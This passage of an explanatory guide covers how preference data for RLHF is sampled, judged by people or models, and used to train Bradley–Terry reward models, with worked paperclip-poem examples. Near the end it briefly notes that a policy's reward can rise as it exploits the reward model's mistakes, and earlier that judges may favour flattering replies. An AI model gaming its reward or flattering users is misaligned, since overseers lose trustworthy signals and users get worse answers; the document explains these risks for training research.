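If the two judges agree with each other but the expert disagrees with them, the judges are probably rewarding something superficial, such as length, and the team needs better judges or clearer instructions. The expert should also say whether each pick is good enough to give to a user. If the picks easily beat the alternatives but are still poor, the model should be trained on written answers before it is trained on choices.

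## Sampling the candidates and having them compared

Before a team can collect preferences, it needs candidate answers to compare. Sampling settings that make these answers more varied can also make them worse.

### Temperature and top-p

At a temperature of T, the software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T before each draw and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. The effect is easy to see if each paperclip poem is treated as a single token:

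| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 53% | 40% | 33% |
| Poem B | 30% | 30% | 28% |
| Poem C | 13% | 20% | 23% |
| Poem D | 3% | 10% | 16% |
| Chance that a batch of four contains D | 13% | 34% | 51% |

When the only options are four readable poems, a higher temperature just gives a better chance of sampling D. A real model chooses each token from tens of thousands, most of which would be mistakes at any given point. If those mistakes have a combined probability of 0.1% per token at T = 1, about 90% of 100-token answers are free of mistakes. If a higher temperature raises that probability to 2%, only 13% are.

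Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens. The software sorts the tokens from most to least likely, keeps them until their probabilities add up to p, discards the rest and rescales the probabilities of those it kept. A top-p of 0.9 would remove most of the mistakes. In the four-poem example it would also remove D, because A, B and C already add up to 0.9. Real software applies the cutoff to one token at a time instead of to whole poems, which is gentler, but it can still remove the unexpected word that makes a poem good.

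Published settings vary. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) sampled candidates at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9. Ouyang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 to sample InstructGPT's answers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that its trained models gave better answers without top-p, presumably because they had been trained without it. Reading about twenty batches is a practical way to check the settings. If the candidates look alike, the temperature is too low, and if they contain garbled words, the temperature or top-p is too high.

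### How many candidates to sample

If each candidate has a chance p of being good, it has a chance 1 − p of not being good, and all N candidates fail with a chance of (1 − p)^N. So

P(at least one good candidate) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.1, as for poem D, the chance that the poem appears at least once is 34% with four candidates, 81% with 16 and 99.9% with 64. Going from 4 to 16 candidates raises the chance far more than going from 16 to 64. Poem E, which the model writes once in a thousand tries, has only a 6% chance of appearing even among 64 candidates.

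The formula requires each prompt's own p, because an average can mislead. Suppose the model writes a good answer 20% of the time on half the prompts and never on the other half. The average is still 10%, but sampling 64 candidates per prompt produces a good answer for only half the prompts, and sampling more won't help with the other half.

Nobody is going to read 64 poems about paperclips and put them in order. One way round this is to let a reward model from an earlier round do the first sift. In part of their project, Bai and colleagues usually had the model write 16 answers for each one that reached a judge, with a reward model choosing which. (The number of candidates and the choice of pairs also affect how well the next reward model learns.)

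Another way to get variety is to use more than one model. Bai and colleagues often ran several versions of their model at once, partly because reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of answers each version gives. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset from NVIDIA with over 40,000 comparisons of answers from 17 models. The two answers to a prompt always came from different models.

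### Why candidates should come from the current model

Most teams that train their own model sample on-policy candidates, meaning answers from that model or a recent version of it. As training changes the model, its answers become less like the older candidates. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the reward model then becomes less and less reliable on the answers the model now writes most often. A comparison between two answers is of little use once the model has stopped writing either.

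In the best direct test, now an old one, Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter models with the same settings and the same number of comparisons. One used about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the starting model. The other used about 15,000 of those, 15,000 of answers selected using a reward model, and 15,000 of answers from RLHF-trained models, which the team replaced roughly every week. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the judges probably got better as the project went on, so the later comparisons may have been better for reasons unrelated to the candidates.

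Newer candidates were also harder to judge, because as the bad poems disappear, judges have to choose between good ones. The team's final reward model predicted the human choice 74% of the time for answers from the starting model, 70% for sifted answers and 67% for answers from the later models.

Li and Khashabi ran a cleaner comparison in 2025, changing only where the candidates came from. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, the direct training method, and used a reward model to pick the winners. Compared with candidates from a pool of other models, the model's own candidates raised its win rate by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding, but lowered it by 2.9 on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. An even mix of the two had the highest overall win rate, at 29.4%, against 27.3% for the model's own candidates and 27.9% for the other models'.

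A plausible explanation is that repeated attempts can lead a model to the right answer to a sum, but not to a style of poem that it never writes. However, the gaps on creative writing are small, and another model judged the results. Comparisons of other models' answers can also be useful. Reward models trained on those in HelpSteer3-Preference beat the best earlier scores on two standard tests by about ten points. Lambert, who recommends on-policy candidates, acknowledges that the need for them is not well documented. A team training a model to write poems has good reason to mix in a few candidates from other sources.

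### What the judge has to decide

The simplest task for a judge is to pick the better of two candidates. Picking the best of four, as Ziegler and colleagues' judges did, gives three pairs, since the winner beats each of the others. A full ranking of K candidates gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between 4 and 9 candidates at a time.

Counting pairs exaggerates how much information a long ranking contains. If a judge ranks D above B and B above A, D must also rank above A, so the third pair adds nothing new. A better measure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible orderings, in bits. There are 24 ways to order four poems (about 4.6 bits) and 362,880 ways to order nine (about 18.5 bits).

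| Format | Pairs | Most information possible, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 1 | 1 |
| Best of four | 3 | 2 |
| Ranking of four | 6 | 4.6 |
| Ranking of nine | 36 | 18.5 |

A ranking of nine answers provides far more information than a single choice. But when the answers are similar, the person ranking them is likely to be more careful about the top and bottom than about the middle.

Judges can also report how strongly they prefer one candidate. Lambert describes a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and Bai and colleagues' eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. HelpSteer3-Preference has six levels and no tie. Developers discard much of this detail before training the reward model. Bai and colleagues threw out comparisons marked with the weakest preference and treated the rest alike. InstructGPT's instructions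 encouraged ties when two answers seemed about equally good, but the team dropped the ties before training. So a tie option mostly stops judges from inventing preferences that would add noise to the data.

The alternative is to rate each answer by itself, for example from 1 to 5 or with a thumbs up or down. Ratings can be turned into comparisons afterwards. This has been done with UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset whose answers were rated by a language model, by pairing the highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

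Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that comparisons come naturally to people but carry less information than ratings, which are harder to collect. Ratings are difficult because people use scales differently. Suppose a generous judge would give D a 6 and B a 5, and a strict judge would give D a 4 and B a 3. Both prefer D. But if the generous judge rates only B and the strict one rates only D, B scores higher, 5 to 4. A single judge who grows stricter over an afternoon causes the same problem. Asking which of two poems is better avoids it, because the same judge assesses both at the same moment. The Bradley–Terry model can also be fitted using comparisons alone.

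### How often judges agree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who produced none of the training data and took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, in a sample of about 320 comparisons.

The 63% agreement is only 13 points above the 50% that choosing at random would give. The fictional judges of the paperclip poems would also agree 63% of the time, averaged over all six pairs. On D against B, for example, where the votes split 73 to 27, two judges chosen at random agree with a probability of 0.73² + 0.27² = 0.61. The 600 choices were still enough to work out every poem's score, because the disagreements averaged out.

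Agreement also understates accuracy. Suppose one answer in each pair is better and each judge independently picks it with probability q. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 73% of the time, each judge is right 84% of the time, and if they agree 63% of the time, each is right 75% of the time. Taking the majority vote of three judges would raise accuracy to 93% and 85%, respectively. This is the strongest argument for paying several people to judge the same pair. It fails when judges share a mistake, such as preferring whichever answer sounds more confident, because more votes then make the mistake look more certain.

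HelpSteer3-Preference reports much higher agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, weighted to penalise opposite verdicts much more than slightly different ones. But Wang, Zeng and colleagues measured it after cleaning the data. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (first answer strongly preferred) to 3 (second answer strongly preferred). The team kept the three verdicts that were closest together and discarded the whole pair if even those were more than two points apart. If five people answered −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, the team would keep 1, 2 and 2 and drop the verdicts of the two people who preferred the first answer. The 0.89 therefore measures agreement in the cleaned data, not how often two people would agree on a new pair.

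Some disagreement comes from asking judges two questions at once. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.7% of the time, compared with 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately. A judge choosing between a useful answer and a harmless one must decide which quality matters more, and people decide differently unless they are told which to put first.

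### Instructions and interface

InstructGPT's instructions asked contractors to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave several examples of each. A helpful answer, for example, responds to the question the user meant to ask, even if the wording was wrong, and does not ramble. While collecting training data, the contractors put helpfulness first. For the final tests, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, unless one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a subject like medicine or law. For borderline cases, the instructions suggested that contractors ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

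InstructGPT's contractors saw the request alongside one answer at a time. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. After rating all the answers, they ranked them. This is slower than clicking on a favourite, but it makes contractors read every answer before choosing.

Bai and colleagues took the opposite approach and mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. The crowdworkers chatted with the model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and continued the conversation from whichever they chose. The team picked people for how well and how inventively they wrote to the model, expecting good writers to be good judges, and did not screen them for agreement. About 20 people produced 80% of the early data. This may explain some of the low agreement. Lambert also worries that the person who wrote the prompt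 may favour the reply that flatters them.

For the safety data in that project, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and were told to choose the *more* harmful reply. This backfired because the comparisons showed the model what to avoid but seldom what a thoughtful response to a harmful request looked like. At one stage the trained models would recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The paper recommends asking for the best reply instead.

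HelpSteer3-Preference shows how much the hiring and supervision of judges can matter. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and those judging science questions needed a relevant degree. They justified every choice in a sentence or two, and could search the web but not use a language model. Scale AI supplied the judges for general, science and coding prompts, who mostly reported clear preferences. Translated supplied the judges for other languages, who mostly reported slight ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trains its staff to be more decisive, though the prompts in other languages may also have been easier. A reward model trained on the reported strength of preference without adjustment could therefore learn differences between the two companies' judges.

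### Cost and delivery

HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 pairs with three judgements each, or more than 120,000 in total, not counting those the team discarded. Few teams can organise that many themselves, so most hire a specialist company.

According to Lambert, the companies that supply judges plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, so a customer whose model is late cannot easily postpone. New customers with small budgets may have to wait behind larger ones. Customers also have to book early for judges in demand, such as mathematicians and programmers.

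In the first weeks of a six-week contract, the team reads each batch of comparisons and rewrites the instructions where judges misunderstood the task. It also trains the model on each batch, so the next batch can use candidates from the improved model. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 such batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the model should be visibly better. If the training software isn't ready by then, judges go on comparing answers from a model the team doesn't trust, and the data is out of date before anyone uses it. A first-time buyer would benefit from rehearsing the whole cycle on a few hundred cheap comparisons before the contract starts.

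### Asking a model to judge

A language model can compare answers in seconds. Training on its comparisons is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. An early example was Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. People wrote principles for harmless behaviour, and a model used them to choose between answers. People still decide what counts as good, but they do so once, in general terms, instead of for each comparison.

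Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) describe a full procedure in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. The judge model receives instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, then the prompt and the two candidates, and finally "Preferred Response=". The software reads the probabilities the model gives to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescales them to sum to 1. If they are 0.45 and 0.15, the first candidate scores 0.75. The software then swaps the order of the candidates, repeats the process and averages each candidate's two scores.

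For the paperclip poems, the team might ask the judge which poem has the more precise image, which has fewer words that are there only for the rhyme, and which stays closer to the subject, and tell it which of these matters most. A list of criteria like this is called a rubric. Unlike with "which is better?", the team can see what it has asked for and change it, but the judge may reward poems for meeting the criteria when a person would find them lifeless.

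Longer instructions don't always help. Lee and colleagues used a large version of Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. On summaries, it agreed with people 76.1% of the time when given a one-line question and 78.0% when given detailed instructions and asked to explain its reasoning first. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions cut agreement to 69.8%. The judge's size mattered more. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people only 62.7% of the time.

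Lee and colleagues compare the model's 78% with the 73–77% agreement between people on the same collection of summaries. This comparison favors the model, because the model's test included only pairs on which the human judge had been highly confident.

A better test is what happens to a model trained on the labels. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on the model's choices and another on people's, and had people evaluate both:

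| | Trained on a model's choices | Trained on people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the supervised model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the supervised model's | 63% | 64% |
| Share of replies rated harmless (supervised model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When people compared the policy trained on human labels with the one trained on model labels, they had no clear preference. The model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as the human ones. Even with a judge no larger than the policy, training produced summaries that people preferred to the supervised model's 68% of the time, though this judge's choices were worse than the large one's. Mixing human and model choices gave no improvement over human choices alone.

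Judge models have since improved a great deal. In a 2025 study, *HumanAgencyBench*, 468 crowdworkers and OpenAI's o3 model scored 900 answers for how well an AI assistant supported its user's control over decisions. O3's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual people's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. The researchers tended to side with o3 when they looked at the disagreements.

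Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models in March and April 2026. On JudgeBench, a set of comparisons in which one answer is objectively correct, GPT-4o from 2024 picked the right answer 67% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, both from February 2026, did so 96% of the time. On MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, all three models scored between 83% and 85%. The newer models were therefore much better at identifying correct answers but hardly any better at predicting preferences. This may be partly because people's preferences differ, so no judge could match them all.

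The paper mainly argues that raw agreement figures overstate how well a judge matches people. On MT-Bench, a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time has a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.5. Chance agreement explains only part of this drop, since 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.7. The rest probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure excludes, as a judge that is good at picking winners can still be bad at recognizing when two answers are equally good.

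A judge's performance on one test also only weakly predicts its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth out of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A team should therefore test its judge on the task it will be used for, with about 200 pairs that people have already compared. If the judge agrees with people on 80% of those pairs, its true agreement rate is probably between about 74% and 86%.

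### What model judges get wrong

Some judges favour the candidate shown first, and others the one shown second. The simplest check is to have the judge compare each pair twice, with the order swapped. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges this way, each on 1,200 pairs of summaries, with no ties allowed. The most consistent judge chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, on 24% of pairs. The least consistent, DeepSeek-V3.1, did so on 53%, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

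Norman and colleagues instead measured how far a judge leans towards one position overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each position almost exactly half the time, while Qwen 3 8B, a small model, chose one of them 69% of the time. A small overall lean is reassuring, but it doesn't show that a judge is reliable on each pair, because a judge that favours the first position on some close pairs and the second on others can still look balanced on average.

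Asking a judge the same question again in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B gave consistent verdicts more than 95% of the time when asked this way, yet it was the most biased judge in the study. The usual remedy is to average the results from both orders, as Lee and colleagues do, or to keep only the pairs on which both orders give the same winner. Keeping only those pairs discards the close calls, so the reward model will probably get little training on them.

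Length bias is more disputed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes a persistent tendency to score longer answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, with correlations below 0.011. But they used only one set of instructions and one set of questions, so their result doesn't show that the bias has gone. The team can easily check for it by counting how often the longer candidate wins, for the model and for people on the same pairs. If people choose the longer poem 55% of the time and the model chooses it 75% of the time, the model is rewarding length.

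Judges may also favour their own outputs over those of other models, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls self-preference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a strong model's answer may win simply because it is better, which makes self-preference hard to measure. Separating self-preference from a real difference in quality requires a comparison with independent verdicts.

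When all the candidates come from one policy, the judge cannot favour one model over another, but it can still favour the candidates that sound most like its own writing. Over many updates, the policy would drift towards the judge's style. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using a judge from a different model family. It also warns that model judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong, and swapping the order of the candidates will not reveal this bias.

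People have biases too, though the order of the answers seems to affect their judgments only slightly. In HelpSteer3-Preference, where −3 means a strong preference for the first answer and 3 means a strong preference for the second, the average score was −0.003.

### The winner may still be a bad answer

A comparison shows only that one candidate was better than the others in its batch. In the paperclip example, 13% of batches of four contain neither B nor D (0.6⁴). The clumsy poem C wins most of those, and in 2.6% of all batches every candidate is A. A team that treated every winner as an example of a good answer would therefore train the model on some bad poems.

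When a question is factual, the preferred answer can be false. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, though they could have found this out by clicking them.

Asking judges whether either response is valid can catch some of these cases. HelpSteer3-Preference removed any pair if even one judge answered that neither response was valid. InstructGPT's ratings from 1 to 7 can also show that all the answers are poor. Four answers rated 2, 2, 1 and 1 still have an order, but even the best of them is not good enough to send to a user.

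## Training a reward model on the choices

Once the comparisons are in, the next step is to train the reward model that will score answers no judge has read.

### A language model with one output

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer. For each token, the earlier layers turn the text up to that point into a list of several thousand numbers. The new layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give a single score. In *Lecture 2* of the course on RLHF, Lambert takes the score at the token that marks the end of the answer, because by then the model has processed the prompt and the whole answer.

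The rest of the network keeps what it already learned about language, along with its strengths and weaknesses. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several open language models. Those built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged mathematics better than those built on Llama models ten times the size.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), reward models range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, and larger ones generally perform better on unfamiliar text. But the reward model can be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT. The smaller model saved a lot of computing, and training a reward model as large as the policy could be unstable.

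### From choices to a loss

Bradley and Terry published their rule in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning is its share of the pair's combined strength:

P(X beats Y) = strength of X / (strength of X + strength of Y)

A strength must be positive, but a neural network's output can be negative, so the strength is e raised to the power of the score. In the paperclip example, poem D's score of 2 gives it a strength of 7.39 and B's score of 1 gives it 2.72. D's chance of beating B is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of X gives the logistic form used earlier, σ(score of X − score of Y).

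Training looks for the parameters that make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of a whole set of choices is the product of the probabilities of the individual ones. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into something to minimise. For each comparison, this leaves

loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected),

and the training program averages it over all the comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences in score.

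### What one comparison changes

In a training step, each comparison pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down by the same amount. The size of the push is the steepness of the loss, 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. This equals the probability that the reward model had given to the rejected answer being preferred.

Suppose a judge prefers D to A. The effect depends on how the reward model scored them beforehand:

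| Scores before the step | Probability given to the judge's choice | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| D three points above A | 0.953 | 0.05 | 0.047 |
| D and A equal | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| D three points below A | 0.047 | 3.05 | 0.953 |

The confident mistake moves the scores twenty times as much as the confident success. Teams usually want this, but it also magnifies the judges' errors. If a judge clicks on A by accident when the reward model already scores D three points higher, that click gets a push of 0.953.

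With many judges, the pushes balance when the predicted chances match how often each answer won. D beat A 88 times out of 100. At a gap of 2, each of those 88 choices pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.12, and each of the other 12 pushes them together with a force of 0.88. Both totals are about 10.5, so the gap stays at 2.

If all 100 judges had preferred D, no choices would push the scores back together. The loss is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, and it keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap fits best, as with the single ranking of the four poems. In practice, contradictory choices on similar answers and stopping training early both keep the gap from growing too wide. Lambert says that reward models typically train for only one pass through the comparisons, but eight of the eighteen best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained had made two.

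The loss depends only on the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so it would not change if a different constant were added to the scores for each prompt. If a poem about paperclips scores 3 and a poem written for another prompt, about a goldfish, scores 1, that doesn't prove that the first poem is better. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all of their reward model's scores by one constant so that the human demonstrations had an average score of zero.

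### Using whole rankings

At first, the InstructGPT team shuffled the pairs from all its contractors' rankings together. After a single pass through them, the reward model had overfitted, so it fitted the training pairs closely but did worse on new ones. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass trained the model on the same answer up to eight times.

Ouyang and colleagues fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch and averaging their losses. The reward model then learns from the whole ranking in one step, and processes each of the nine answers only once rather than once for every pair it appears in. Accuracy on new comparisons was much higher.

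Another approach, the Plackett–Luce model, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on. With the poems' scores, the judge has a 58% chance of picking D first, then a 51% chance of picking B from the remaining three, then a 62% chance of picking C over A. Multiplying these gives the ranking D, B, C, A a probability of 18%, compared with 4% if all 24 orders were equally likely. With only two answers, the model is the same as the Bradley–Terry rule.

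If judges also report how strongly they prefer an answer, the training program can subtract a margin from the gap between the two answers' scores before computing the loss. The reward model then has to score strongly preferred answers further above the rejected ones. The gains have been small. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, raised accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7% on one set of human comparisons. Meta used a margin for Llama 2 and dropped it for Llama 3.

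### Which pairs to build from N candidates

Many teams sample N answers and, rather than rank them all, pair the best with either the worst or a random one of the others. A larger N tends to produce a better best answer, but *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that it also has a drawback.

They first work out what a reward model would learn from unlimited data if the judge always picked the best candidate. The exact formula needs a simplification, in which the rejected answer is a fresh sample from the model and not one of the losing candidates. The learned score is then the logarithm of a ratio: how often an answer wins a batch of N, divided by how often the model writes it. For the four poems, with A's score set to 0, the formula gives:

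| Poem | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 2.1 | 7.2 |
| B | 1.3 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| D | 1.6 | 4.0 | 15.8 |

The order is right in every column, as Pukdee and colleagues prove it must be. But the gaps depend on N and on how often the model writes each poem, so they no longer measure how strongly judges prefer one poem to another. Wide gaps are useful when data is limited and the learned scores contain errors. An error of one point could put B above D at N = 2, where the gap is 0.2, but not at N = 16, where it is 2.6.

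The cost is in the comparisons that disappear. These are the shares of pairs that the four-poem model would produce, leaving out pairs in which both poems are the same:

| Pair | N = 2 | N = 16, best against random | N = 16, best against worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and A | 11% | 38% | 81% |
| D and B | 9% | 28% | under 0.1% |
| D and C | 6% | 19% | under 0.1% |
| B and A | 34% | 10% | 19% |
| B and C | 17% | 5% | under 0.1% |
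| C and A | 23% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A batch of sixteen almost always contains B or D, so C almost never wins, and the reward model gets almost no direct evidence on whether C is better than A. Pairing the best with the worst also removes the comparison between D and B, the two best poems. Pukdee and colleagues call this a loss of connectivity. They show that the gaps grow in proportion to N, while connectivity can shrink exponentially.

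Given this trade-off, they recommend a larger N when labels are scarce, so that each pair is easier to learn from, and a smaller N when labels are plentiful, so that the saved computing can go to more pairs.

To test the rule, they took prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, generated answers with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and used an existing reward model to choose the winners. A new reward model trained on 2,048 best-against-random pairs with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The N = 2 set needed half as many generated answers, 16,384 instead of 32,768. With little data, pairing the best answer with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random one, but with more data the two were about equal. In a separate test on artificial data, N = 2 eventually overtook N = 8 by up to ten points, while on UltraFeedback it only caught up.

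The saving in labels depends on what counts as a label. A knockout tournament among 16 answers takes 15 comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that it takes about log₂ N, but that is the number of rounds, which is 4 for N = 16. Finding 2,048 winners this way would require 30,720 comparisons, against 8,192 for the N = 2 set. A larger N saves human effort only if a judge can pick the best of sixteen almost as fast as the better of two. They point out that this may be true of images, but it is unlikely for poems and certainly not true of essays. A team that runs the tournament should also train on all 15 results instead of keeping one pair.

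The range of candidates matters as well as their number. In another of their experiments, on a dataset about harmful answers, adding more low-scoring answers made the reward model more accurate, and adding more high-scoring ones made it much less accurate. A reward model that separates harmful answers from acceptable ones needs many training examples near the boundary between the two.

### Checking the result

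The simplest check is the reward model's accuracy on comparisons kept out of training, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the answer the judge chose. These comparisons should come from different prompts than the training comparisons, and ideally from different users. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user, so that no user's requests appeared in both the training and held-out sets.

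Because judges disagree, even a perfect reward model would score below 100% on this test, and an accuracy in the low seventies can be close to the limit. The scores in the paperclip example fit the fictional judges almost exactly but would predict only 73% of their individual choices. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models reached 72.4%, about the rate at which their contractors agreed with one another.

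RewardBench 2 avoids much of this uncertainty by using questions on which one answer is clearly better. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts the reward model has to give one good answer a higher score than three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. A reward model with a 75% chance of scoring the good answer above each bad one would get all three comparisons right only 42% of the time, if its errors were independent.

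The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth set contains prompts with several equally good answers, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow. For these prompts, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favoring one right answer over another.

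### Reward models that write out their reasoning

A plain reward model has to reduce an answer to one number in a single pass, and the label it learns from doesn't show which quality decided the choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that plain reward models therefore tend to pick up surface features that happen to correlate with winning. The alternative is a judge model that writes an analysis of the candidates before giving a verdict.

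The judge writes several analyses of the same pair, and reinforcement learning favors those that end in the verdict the human label gives, so nobody has to write example analyses for the judge to imitate. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) divides the analysis into two steps. The judge first picks a few relevant criteria, such as factual accuracy, from a list of nine and notes possible problems. It then rereads the answers with those problems in mind. The resulting models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, had the best overall results on three standard tests. One strong plain scorer in the comparison got 94% on the easiest test but only 67% and 60% on the other two.

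Other results are less one-sided. In mid-2025, a plain scorer with 8 billion parameters led the RewardBench 2 table at 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging from written instructions, scored 79.5%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. Gemini did far better than the scorer at mathematics, where writing out the steps helps most, with 90% against 78%. Neither Gemini nor Claude was trained specifically as a reward model, and both are now old.

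*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) combines the two designs. Its model reasons before giving a number, and training favors reasoning that makes the number more accurate. The paper reports better results than either design alone.

Reasoning takes more compute, though, because the judge may write hundreds of tokens for each verdict, while a plain scorer needs a single pass over the answer. This is one reason plain scorers are still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, used one with 8 billion parameters and subtracted a penalty for length.

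More accurate judges don't always train better policies. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared judges that reason before answering with judges that reply with only "A" or "B". The reasoning judges were more accurate at all five sizes, but in seven of eight matched tests on creative writing, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

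### How far accuracy predicts the trained model

A reward model's accuracy predicts how well it will perform in some uses much better than in others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. The quality of the picks correlated strongly with the models' RewardBench 2 scores, at 0.87.

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that direct training with DPO had reached. Above a basic standard, a higher RewardBench 2 score improved the policy little. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse because they had been built from a different starting model than the policy or trained on different kinds of prompt.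 The policy was an early version of Tülu 3, and even reward models built on Meta's own fine-tuned Llama 3.1 were a poor match for it, although both come from the same base model. The researchers recommend applying the recipe of a top reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

In *R-Align* (2026), two judges had similar accuracy on standard tests, and each was used to train a copy of the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed. Wang and colleagues had a better outcome in their paper on how reward models fall behind their policies. They raised a reward model's average over six tests from 76.0% to 77.3%, and the policy's win rate on a set of difficult prompts rose from 30.2% to 33.9%.

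*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) explains part of the mismatch. Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but the damage from a wrong score depends on the policy. If the policy almost never writes an answer, scoring it wrongly makes little difference, at least over a limited amount of training, whereas scoring a common, bad answer too high does real harm.

Some reward model errors help training. Poem B is decent and starts out three times as likely as D, so training can settle on B for a long time. A reward model that scored B too low would move the policy towards D sooner. Shang and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified setting. They also tested accuracy measures that give harmful errors more weight. These usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but sometimes still only weakly.

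A team should therefore test its reward model on fresh answers from the policy it is about to train. Judges can compare the answer the reward model scores highest out of several with a random one, as in the test done before spending money. The team should then do a short training run and have people judge the results. Human judgment is needed because the reward also rises when the policy exploits the reward model's mistakes.

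### When judges want different things

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise around a single ranking. If 55 judges out of 100 prefer D to B, D's score should be 0.2 higher than B's, whether all 100 found the choice difficult or 55 love D and 45 hate it. Critics object that in the second case the score averages away a real difference in taste. This is how the inoffensive haiku ranked first earlier, although most judges liked D best.

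One reply is that nobody has to believe people's values fit on a single scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation and the score as a stand-in for whatever the judges were responding to. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help the 45 judges.

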